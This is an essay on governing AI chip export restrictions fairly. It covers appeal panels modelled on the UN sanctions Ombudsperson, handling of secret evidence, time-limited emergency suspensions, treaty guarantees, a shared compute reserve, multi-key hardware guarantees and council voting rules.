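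Some people would want to object to a sale that the supplier had approved. If an interior ministry were buying processors to read private messages, its critics would be in the most danger, but a system open only to disappointed buyers would exclude them. Exiles or human rights groups could put evidence before the panel on their behalf, anonymously if necessary. The panel could then send the approval back for reconsideration, but it could not ban the sale.

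### How people on the UN sanctions list won a review

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaida. UN member states had to freeze his assets. He denied the link, but no independent body at the UN could consider his case. A listed person had to persuade a government to raise the case with the committee, which acted by consensus, so any of its 15 members could keep a name on the list. From 2006 people could send removal requests directly to a UN office, but it only passed them on.

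Kadi challenged the freeze in the European Union's courts. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him. The EU had not told him the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself and judges could not review the case properly. The court said it was judging EU law, not the Security Council's resolution. It left the freeze in place for up to three months to let the EU correct its procedure.

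The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, invited his comments and listed him again. He sued a second time. In July 2013 the Court of Justice held that judges had to check for themselves that at least one of the stated reasons had a sufficiently solid factual basis, so a summary of allegations without evidence was not enough.

The first judgment meant that the Security Council's sanctions would have a large gap if European courts kept striking them down. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests from people on the al-Qaida list. Kadi used the new procedure, and the committee removed him in October 2012, eleven years after it had listed him and before his second European case had ended.

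#### How a recommendation takes effect

At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and removal still needed consensus. In June 2011 the Security Council changed the rule so that if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep it. A member can also take the question to the full Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

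The reversal matters a great deal. Suppose each member is 80% likely to want to keep a name, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is:

0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5%

Even if governments confer before they vote, one doubtful member can stop the committee from overriding the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name. Neither the committee nor the Council overrode such a recommendation in the Ombudsperson's first decade. On the US Entity List, by contrast, one doubtful department can stop a removal.

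By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions, according to the UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The committee had decided 102 of them through the full procedure, granting 71 and denying 31. This success rate of about 70% doesn't measure how many listings were mistakes, because the Ombudsperson asks whether there is good enough reason to keep someone on the list today. A person who left al-Qaida years ago may succeed even if the original listing was sound. People with strong cases are also more likely to apply.

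#### What remains weak

The procedure is slow. Yassine Chekkouri's case reached the committee in June 2023. Gathering information took six months, and the Ombudsperson needed another four to talk to him and write the report. The committee removed him in August 2024, 14 months after the start, and formally notified him two weeks later.

The Ombudsperson also depends on the governments whose decisions are under review. In the two cases that ended between March and September 2024, seven states did not answer requests for information. The Ombudsperson at the time was Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia appointed in January 2022 (European Sanctions, *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed*, 2022). He complained that the office still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, which runs its administration. Uncertain funding was disrupting plans to interview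 petitioners in person, which he considered critical for judging whether they were telling the truth. The post was also vacant for almost a year from August 2017.

The mandate of the UN Office of the Ombudsperson runs only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The office covers only the al-Qaida and Islamic State list, and most people on other UN lists have no comparable review. The office suspects that many listed people don't know it exists, which may be why so few apply. This is a good reason to make a chip supplier explain in every refusal letter how to appeal.

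The Ombudsperson procedure gives listed people an independent hearing and a remedy that usually works, much more than they had in 2001. But they can use it only after the sanctions have taken effect, and the Security Council can still overrule the result. A chip buyer should be able to see the case against it sooner and get an answer within weeks.

### Secret evidence

Governments often say they can't explain a refusal without exposing an informant or a method of surveillance. The UN handles this by letting the Ombudsperson see material that the petitioner may not. By September 2024 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information, and one more on an ad hoc basis. These settle in advance what the Ombudsperson may repeat in a report. Since June 2024 petitioners have received the report itself, with only security-sensitive passages removed,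 instead of a summary.

People can't answer an accusation they never see, even if an honest official reviews it. British courts let a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argue against secret evidence for the accused. After reading the evidence, the advocate usually can't discuss it with them. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under anti-terrorism control orders must still learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. Telling someone "you met this man in March" might be enough, even if the informant's name stayed secret, but "you have links with extremists" would not be.

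Much of the evidence about chip diversion is less sensitive than this. Customs data, company registers and serial numbers can usually be given directly to the buyer. An accusation about chips is also easier to disprove. Kadi could not show an inspector that he had no links with al-Qaida, but a data centre accused of selling 600 processors can invite an inspector to count them. A count does not show who has been using the processors over the internet, so settling an accusation of improper renting would also require customer records.

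The hardest evidence to handle would be an intercepted message from inside the buyer's government. Unlike most people accused under control orders, a buyer state has an intelligence service, which might identify the source from even a vague summary. The supplier could show the message to the panel and to a special advocate from a third country, and tell the buyer very little about it. The buyer would then have a weaker right than it should.

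If the supplier won't show its evidence even to the panel, the panel should decide without it. The Court of Justice adopted this rule in the second Kadi case. A supplier might then lose a case in which its suspicion was right, but if undisclosed evidence counted, it could win any case by claiming to have some.

### A refused licence, day by day

Suppose the supplier refuses the democratic buyer's order for 4,000 processors. An informant has told its officials that the distributor sold servers to a smuggling ring last year and plans to divert 600 of these processors. The supplier has accepted a three-member panel drawn by lot from a list that supplier and buyer states agreed together. (How to make it obey the panel is a separate problem.) The appeal might go like this:

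| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The licensing office refuses the order. It cites the published rule on diversion and explains how to appeal. |
| 5 | The data centre appeals. The manufacturer has to keep its place in the queue. |
| 10 | The office gives the panel its whole file. A special advocate reads the secret part. |
| 15 | The data centre receives a summary: officials believe the distributor has diverted chips before and will do so again. |
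| 25 | The data centre replies. It offers to use another distributor and to let inspectors count the chips. |
| 35 | The panel holds a hearing, with a closed session on the informant's report. |
| 45 | The panel publishes its decision and as much of its reasoning as it safely can. |
| 50 | If the buyer has won, the office issues the licence. If the office does nothing, the panel's decision takes the licence's place. |

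The data centre's operators never learn that there was an informant, but they don't need to, because the summary names the company under suspicion and they can replace it. The panel would probably order the office to grant a licence on condition that the manufacturer ships directly to the data centre and inspectors check the serial numbers twice a year.

If the file instead showed that the data centre's director planned to rent the processors to a weapons laboratory, a new distributor would not help, and the panel should uphold the refusal. If the file contained only complaints about the buyer's foreign policy, the refusal would fail because it lacked a public reason. In either case, the panel could ask, roughly as the Ombudsperson does, whether the restriction has a reasonable and credible basis. This standard requires less than proof, so it leaves the supplier some room for caution.

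Fifty days is fast for a legal process. At its recent rate of growth, world computing capacity would rise by about 18% in that time, compared with about 80% during the steps that lead up to a BIS appeal. A small buyer might struggle to reply to the summary in ten days, so the data centre should be able to ask for more time. The licensing office should not, because it loses nothing from delay.

### When the danger will not wait

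A supplier could object that even 50 days is too long when a new model can find flaws in every major operating system. This objection is weak for an ordinary refusal, since the chips stay in the warehouse while the panel works. It is much stronger for models that people use over the internet and for chips already running, since a dangerous training run could finish before the panel held its hearing.

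The Roman republic had an office for dangers of this kind. When an invasion or revolt threatened the city, the Senate could ask one of the two consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, to name a dictator. The dictator could act without consulting anyone, and the people he punished had no right of appeal. But he did not appoint himself, and he had to step down when the task was done or after six months at most. He also had no power to change the constitution, so the consuls, the Senate and the tribunes, who defended ordinary citizens, stayed in place.

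Machiavelli defended the office in the *Discourses on Livy*. He argued that republics act slowly because no official can do everything alone. A republic with no lawful way to act quickly must either keep its rules and be ruined or break them to save itself. Breaking them may do good once, but it gets people used to broken rules, and someone will later break them for a bad purpose. He therefore thought it safer to provide for emergencies in the law.

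Machiavelli contrasted the dictators with the Decemvirs, ten men whom Rome chose in 451 BC to write its laws. Rome suspended the consuls and tribunes while the Decemvirs worked, so nobody was left to watch them, and they became tyrants. He thought unchecked power does harm when it is held for a long period, which he took to be a year or more, whatever the office is called.

The later history of the dictatorship is less encouraging. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit and rewrote the constitution, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Machiavelli argued that men with armies like theirs would have taken power under some other title. He was probably right, but that means the legal limits worked only while other Romans were strong enough to enforce them.

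A time limit does little if the person who holds the power can extend it. American export controls are a milder example. The main export-control statute lapsed in August 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018. The emergency had to be renewed every year, and each year the president renewed it.

### Restrictions that lapse

A rule for temporary chip restrictions could draw on the Roman limits and the UN's reversed default. The periods below are a judgement about what is practical, and others might work as well.

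- The licensing office may suspend a delivery or a service at once, for up to seven days, if it names a specific danger.
- The suspension continues after day 7 only if an independent panel member on call finds the evidence credible.
- It ends on day 30 unless the full panel hears the affected parties and confirms it.
- No suspension lasts longer than six months. The office can impose another only if it has new evidence and the panel agrees.
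- The office may not use a suspension to change general thresholds, country lists or the panel's own powers.

The supplier could impose a restriction before the panel ruled, so a slow panel could not stop it from acting on a sudden threat. But if the panel failed to meet or could not agree, the restriction would end. The panel's inaction would therefore work against the supplier, which has most of the evidence and can usually do the most to speed up the process. Other states would also have some reason to keep the panel properly funded and staffed, because a justified restriction would last only if the panel confirmed it.

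A panel might let a justified restriction lapse. For a model that could help someone design a pathogen, one such mistake might do more harm than many years of needless restrictions. The panel can allow for this by requiring less evidence at first and when the possible harm is greater. A single credible report might justify suspending a laboratory's access for 30 days. If the supplier still had only that report after six months, the case for continuing the restriction would be much weaker, because a real threat would probably have produced other evidence by then.

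Under the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, foreign users lost access for 19 days. The order would have ended before the panel's 30-day hearing, so only the first check could have helped them. The evidence about software flaws would probably have satisfied the panel member that some restriction was needed, but the member could have asked why the order covered a Canadian clinic. Some services can't wait even seven days, so if a hospital would lose a working system, the first check should come within a day or two.

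The November 2026 rule would have had to take one of two forms. BIS could have treated its list of five countries as an ordinary rule and heard from those countries before the rule took effect. Or it could have called the matter urgent, restricted particular shipments while the panel reviewed the evidence, and written a permanent rule within six months, by 19 May 2027. Trade data might have persuaded the panel about Malaysia, but unless BIS had unpublished evidence about Brazil, the restrictions on Brazilian shipments would have ended by day 30.

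## What could bind the supplier states themselves?

An appeal panel can order a supplier state to release 4,000 processors, but it can't seize them if the state refuses. In his work on relations between peoples, Pettit doubts that international bodies can restrain the strongest states. His example is a case that the United States lost in 1986, after which it ignored the ruling.

*Nicaragua Shall Not Be the Patrimony of Imperialists* recounts how American operatives mined Nicaragua's harbours and attacked ships in its waters in 1983 and 1984. The United States was also supporting the contras, rebels who wanted to overthrow the government. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost, and withdrew from the case. In June 1986 the judges ruled that the United States had broken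 international law and owed compensation. The United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance. It never paid, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government on better terms with Washington dropped the claim.

Pettit suggests two remedies. States can build shared standards of justification, so that even a strong state has to defend its conduct in terms that others accept. Weaker states can also form alliances to resist demands that none of them could resist alone.

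Shared standards can have some effect even if nobody enforces them. In April 1984, two years before the judgment, the US Senate voted 84 to 12 against spending money on mining Nicaragua's harbours. Many senators evidently thought the mining violated standards they themselves accepted. But a buyer state can't rely on this, because few voters in a supplier state will hear of a refused chip licence. The buyer needs to know what would happen if the supplier wanted to break any proposed limit on its power.

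### Treaties, statutes and guarantees

The Nicaragua judges also ruled on trade, which matters more for chips. The United States had cut its quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and, in May 1985, imposed a general embargo. The judges held that neither measure broke the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs, because a state may stop trading with another unless it has promised to continue. But they found that the embargo broke promises about trade that the two countries had made in a 1956 treaty of friendship.

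The treaty's exception covered only measures that were necessary, whereas the security exception in world trade law covers those a state considers necessary. The judges therefore decided for themselves whether the embargo was necessary, and did not find that it was. By then the United States had left the treaty, which was simpler, by giving the required year's notice. The treaty ended in May 1986, a month before the judgment.

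By this reasoning, a buyer that wants legal protection needs a specific promise from the supplier. A treaty could commit the supplier to deliveries, let judges review any claim of national security, and require five years' notice of withdrawal. The notice period would give the buyer time to find an alternative, and is about as long as many operators expect a processor to last. But if the supplier broke the treaty without withdrawing, the buyer might be left with a judgment it could not enforce, as Nicaragua was.

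American judges are in a better position to bind the United States because American officials normally obey them, but the judges need an American law to apply. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners whom the authorities had not told of their right to consular help. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts did not have to enforce that ruling unless Congress made it part of domestic law, and Texas executed one of the 51 that August.

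Congress could write a chip treaty's promises into the export-control statute and let foreign buyers sue if they are broken. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then no longer change those terms by press release or private letter. Congress could still repeal the law, and in American courts a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. But repeal would normally need a vote in both chambers and the president's signature, so buyers would have warning and the American companies that sell to them would have time to object.

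A government can also negotiate its own guarantee of access. Woodward and Rogoyski put such guarantees first in their strategy for states that depend on foreign AI. They are writing about finished models, which users can lose overnight, as they did in June 2026. An advantage of chips is that the supplier can deliver part of the guarantee in advance. The hospital data centre could ask for 400 spare processors to be delivered before the hospitals gave up their old systems.

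The promise of later deliveries needs a penalty behind it. Suppose processors cost $30,000 each, and the supplier state deposits the price of the whole order with a bank in a third country:

4,000 × $30,000 = $120 million

If an agreed panel finds that the supplier has broken the guarantee, the bank pays the buyer, which can rent computing power while it looks for another source. The US government spends as much as the deposit in less than ten minutes, so losing it would not stop a determined president, though it might stop a licensing office whose officials would have to explain the loss to Congress. A guarantee like this would protect the buyer reasonably well against carelessness and minor quarrels, but not in a serious dispute.

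### A reserve for buyers that lose their supply

A reserve would help buyers after a supplier broke its promise, and one exists for nuclear fuel. Most reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which only a few countries can produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, keeps 90 tonnes of it at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, for countries whose supply fails. That is enough to power a large city for three years. Kazakhstan operates the site, but the agency owns and controls the uranium, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington.

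A country that wants fuel applies to the agency's Director General, who checks the request against conditions that its board approved in advance. The IAEA lists five:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The country can't get fuel on the market, from another state or in any other way.
- The agency's latest safeguards report found that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material.
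- The board is not considering any problem with the country's safeguards.
- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the fuel.

The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and needs the agency's consent to enrich it further or pass it on.

None of the conditions concerns foreign policy, so a country that a supplier cut off over its votes at the United Nations could still qualify for fuel. The supplier would have no formal veto, but it might have an informal one. The Director General can't release fuel while the board is considering a safeguards problem, and a supplier with enough allies on the board could try to put such a problem on the agenda.

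Chips are harder to store than uranium because a warehouse full of processors would sit unused and lose much of its value within a few years. A working data centre in a neutral country would make a better reserve. It could rent out its capacity in normal times, use the rent to replace old processors, and give priority to any country that a supplier had cut off. Users would connect over the internet, so the reserve would not need to ship anything. The uranium bank needed a transport route, and Dalton (2015), in *IAEA Governors Asked To Approve Kazakhstan LEU Bank Agreement*, reported that the board was considering an agreement to move the material through Russia.

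A chip reserve of 20,000 processors could stand in for the data centres of five countries like the one in the example. It would be too small if a supplier cut off fifty countries at once. The fuel bank has a similar limit, and the agency's staff described it as "designed to be used rarely".

The legal difficulty is greater. The agency bought its uranium from French and Kazakh companies, but under the foreign direct product rule, a chip reserve would need American permission to buy almost any advanced processor. The United States could also restrict remote use of the reserve, as it did for Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres in November 2026. So the reserve could open only if the United States agreed in advance to license its chips and not to restrict its users. If the United States later broke that agreement, the processors already installed would keep working, which would protect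 buyers for a few years as the chips aged.

### Chips with several keyholders

Supplier states could also build limits on their own power into the chips. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check what the chip was doing and block forbidden work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and might also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

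In the wrong hands, this would be the remote shut-off switch that Vipra warned about, so much depends on who can change the rules. A guarantee processor accepts new rules only if they carry digital signatures from parties it recognises, and its designers can decide how many signatures to require. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that requiring several would stop any one party from imposing excessive restrictions alone. A supplier that wanted to halt the hospitals' processors would then have to persuade other states to sign.

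*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also describes chips that need a current licence to keep running. If a licence from any one of nine states were enough, a chip would stop only when all nine refused. That would protect hospitals very well, but also weapons laboratories. Requiring licences from three of the nine might be a sensible compromise, because it would still take seven refusals to stop a chip, but a dangerous laboratory would need the support of three states instead of one.

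Aarne and Petrie also suggest a baseline set of rules that no later vote could remove, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters of chips could run anything, and larger ones could always run certain work that states had already approved. If that work included a hospital's diagnostic system, the hospital might value this guarantee more than its government's vote on new rules. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions.

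The rest of the design is unproven too. The enclosure would have to resist a government that owned the chip and could attack it in private for months. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but could take several years to develop. States would also have to trust that nobody had hidden a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they think such a weakness could be even harder to spot in a physical enclosure.

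Inspectors would therefore have to watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. Suppose they examined one in every thousand, and somebody had slipped in 1,000 altered devices. The chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Some rules may be impossible to enforce through a chip. A chip can count calculations, but even if it could detect that it was controlling a drone, it could not easily detect whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs.

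A supplier that wanted to escape the rules could start making chips without guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues accept this, and hope that the change would be slow enough for other states to react. It would be worse if a supplier secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign any repair and leave everyone else bound. Even if the guarantee processors worked perfectly, they would protect only a buyer's use of chips it already had, and the supplier could still refuse to sell it more.

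### Who holds power when a vote fails

Suppose nine states form a council to decide on chip restrictions, which it could enforce through either treaties or signatures on chips. Suppliers hold four seats, buyers hold five, and every decision takes six votes. The suppliers then need two buyers' votes to impose a restriction, and the buyers need one supplier's vote to remove it.

In a council of n members where a decision takes k votes, n − k + 1 members can block it:

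9 − 6 + 1 = 4

(Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.) The four suppliers can therefore block the removal of any restriction, and who holds power depends on what happens to a restriction when a vote fails.

| If six members can't agree | The four suppliers, voting together | The five buyers, voting together |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction continues | Can keep it indefinitely | Can't remove it |
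| The restriction lapses | Can't keep it | Can end it |

If the council began with today's American restrictions in force and needed six votes to remove them, the suppliers would give up fairly little. They would need two buyers to support anything new, but they could keep every existing restriction as long as they stayed united. If each restriction instead lapsed after six months unless renewed, the suppliers would need the support of two buyers for every renewal.

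Suppliers could win enough buyers' votes when they had good evidence. Suppose all four suppliers vote to renew a restriction, and each of the five buyers is 60% likely to join them, independently of the others. The chance that at least two buyers do so is 91%. If the evidence is poor and each buyer is only 20% likely to agree, the chance falls to 26%. Suppliers might also offer two of the buyers cheaper chips for their votes. A secret ballot would make such a bargain harder to enforce, but it would also prevent citizens from knowing how their own government voted.

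An expiry date on a chip can have the opposite effect. Aarne and Petrie would have each set of rules expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would then stop working unless its owner installed an update. If every update needed six signatures, the four suppliers could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of states extend the existing rules. If a simple majority of the nine-member council could do so, the five buyers could keep their chips running without any supplier's help.

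The voting rule also needs protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an update could change how chips accept later updates. Six of the nine members could pass an update that lets any four approve later ones, which would give the suppliers control. Such a change should require all nine signatures. Pettit warns that international bodies can also dominate, so a council that controlled chips would itself need checks.

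### Leaving, sharing and hitting back

A treaty, a chip reserve or a council would need the supplier's agreement at the start. Buyers can develop counter-power without that agreement, by becoming able to manage without the supplier or to retaliate against it.

Doing without American chips is hard while Huawei makes so few, and a buyer that relied on Huawei alone would depend on Beijing instead. The buyer would be safer with two suppliers competing for its business. Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, remove one kind of dependence, because no government can withdraw a copy that a hospital already has. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one with 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026, but a model of that size needs many chips to run. Woodward and Rogoyski also find that a strategy of relying on open models is both more capable and more politically exposed than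 people commonly assume.

Buyers could bargain together. For example, five countries that each want 4,000 processors could place a joint order for 20,000 and agree that all five will withdraw if the supplier refuses any of them. This would be a serious threat in an ordinary market, but while production is sold out, the manufacturer would sell the 20,000 to somebody else.

Sharing looks more promising, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states pool their capability by region. If the supplier refused one of the five countries, the other four could each give it remote use of 800 processors, leaving every country with the same number:

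4 × 4,000 ÷ 5 = 3,200 processors

The supplier could retaliate by cutting off all five, but it would then be in a dispute with five governments instead of one. The promise to share is the weak point, because each of the other four would have to give up a fifth of its capacity, perhaps for years, over another state's dispute.

China has been able to retaliate. Its rare-earth controls came the month after BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. The truce of November 2025 suspended both measures. The American notice in the Federal Register (2025) did not mention China or rare earths, and under its terms the Affiliates Rule would automatically take effect again on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted.

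The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did extend the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gave no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the decision to the truce between the two countries. In a matching move, China would suspend its export controls on 16 U.S. entities for another two months as part of an understanding reached in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported a similar extension for bans on trade and investment.

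Retaliation probably got China a result much faster than its 2022 complaint at the World Trade Organization. But the result is only a pause, which originally lasted a year and was most recently extended by two months. A Chinese maker of hospital equipment that is half-owned by a listed company can't safely plan beyond 10 January, and it has no say in whether the pause continues. In his 1997 book, Pettit preferred protecting people through a constitution to giving them the power to retaliate, and the history of the Affiliates Rule supports him.

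Retaliation can also harm bystanders. China's rare-earth controls applied to goods made abroad, so a carmaker in a third country could have lost its supply of magnets because of an American rule about Chinese companies. Most buyers could not retaliate this way, because they control nothing the United States needs as badly as rare earths.

### Pax Silica and the Manchester Compact

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They agreed to treat the protection of supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply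 Chains*, 2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. The reported commitments concern keeping technology out of the wrong hands, and do not include a right to chips, a hearing or a vote on American rules.

Signing the declaration did not spare Singapore from new restrictions. News of the declaration appeared on 16 November. Morrison Foerster records that BIS filed the rule requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore on the same day, and the rule took effect three days later. Singapore's signature may still help its ministers negotiate better access, and the working groups may give them somewhere to complain, but neither would oblige BIS to change anything.

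The Manchester Compact is still only a British proposal. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt the compact. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. A supplier could meet all of these safety aims and still cut off any buyer it chose. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China on board, and neither is likely to welcome strong limits on its own export controls.

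The compact could still help create the shared standards that Pettit wants. Brazil and Indonesia, two of the five countries that BIS named in November, belong to the G20 and could propose, for example, that any member restricting AI chips on safety grounds publish its evidence and let independent experts check it. G20 agreements are not legally binding, so a supplier could ignore the compact without penalty. But Brazil would have an agreed standard to cite when it asked why BIS had called it a diversion risk.

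### Why a supplier might accept limits

The fuel bank shows that a powerful state may help pay for a limit on suppliers. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, pledged $50 million for the bank on condition that others provided $100 million. The Arms Control Association lists the United States among the governments that contributed. The United States had long wanted to stop the spread of enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs, and a country sure of its fuel supply has less reason to build one. Similarly, a buyer sure of its chip supply has less reason to deal with smugglers or switch to Huawei.

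Reliable supply is also worth more to buyers. In the earlier ten-year example, cutting the yearly risk of a cut-off from 30% to 1% gave a buyer about four times as many years of chips. A supplier that could credibly reduce the risk that far might charge more or ask for stricter inspections in return. This incentive is weak while manufacturers can sell everything they make, but it would grow if production caught up with demand.

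Rival powers might also accept limits out of fear of each other. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that have agreed to restrain their AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. If one breaks it, they race for dominance. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a war or the loss of control over AI. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If p is the chance that the bloc that broke the agreement wins when there is no catastrophe, breaking it pays only if:

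1.5 × 0.9 × p > 1, so p > 74%

If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and the agreement becomes much more fragile. Aarne and Petrie call the model simplistic, and nobody knows the true figures. But the model suggests why the United States and China might both accept joint control of chips if each thought a race dangerous and expected the other to notice cheating quickly.

In the model, neither power has a reason to share control with Brazil, because Brazil is not about to win a race for dominance. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could form a bloc with one collective signature, partly to give those states a reason to cooperate. The two powers would need that cooperation because inspectors would have to check data centres in many countries for hidden chips. Buyer states could ask for the signature in return for letting the inspectors in.
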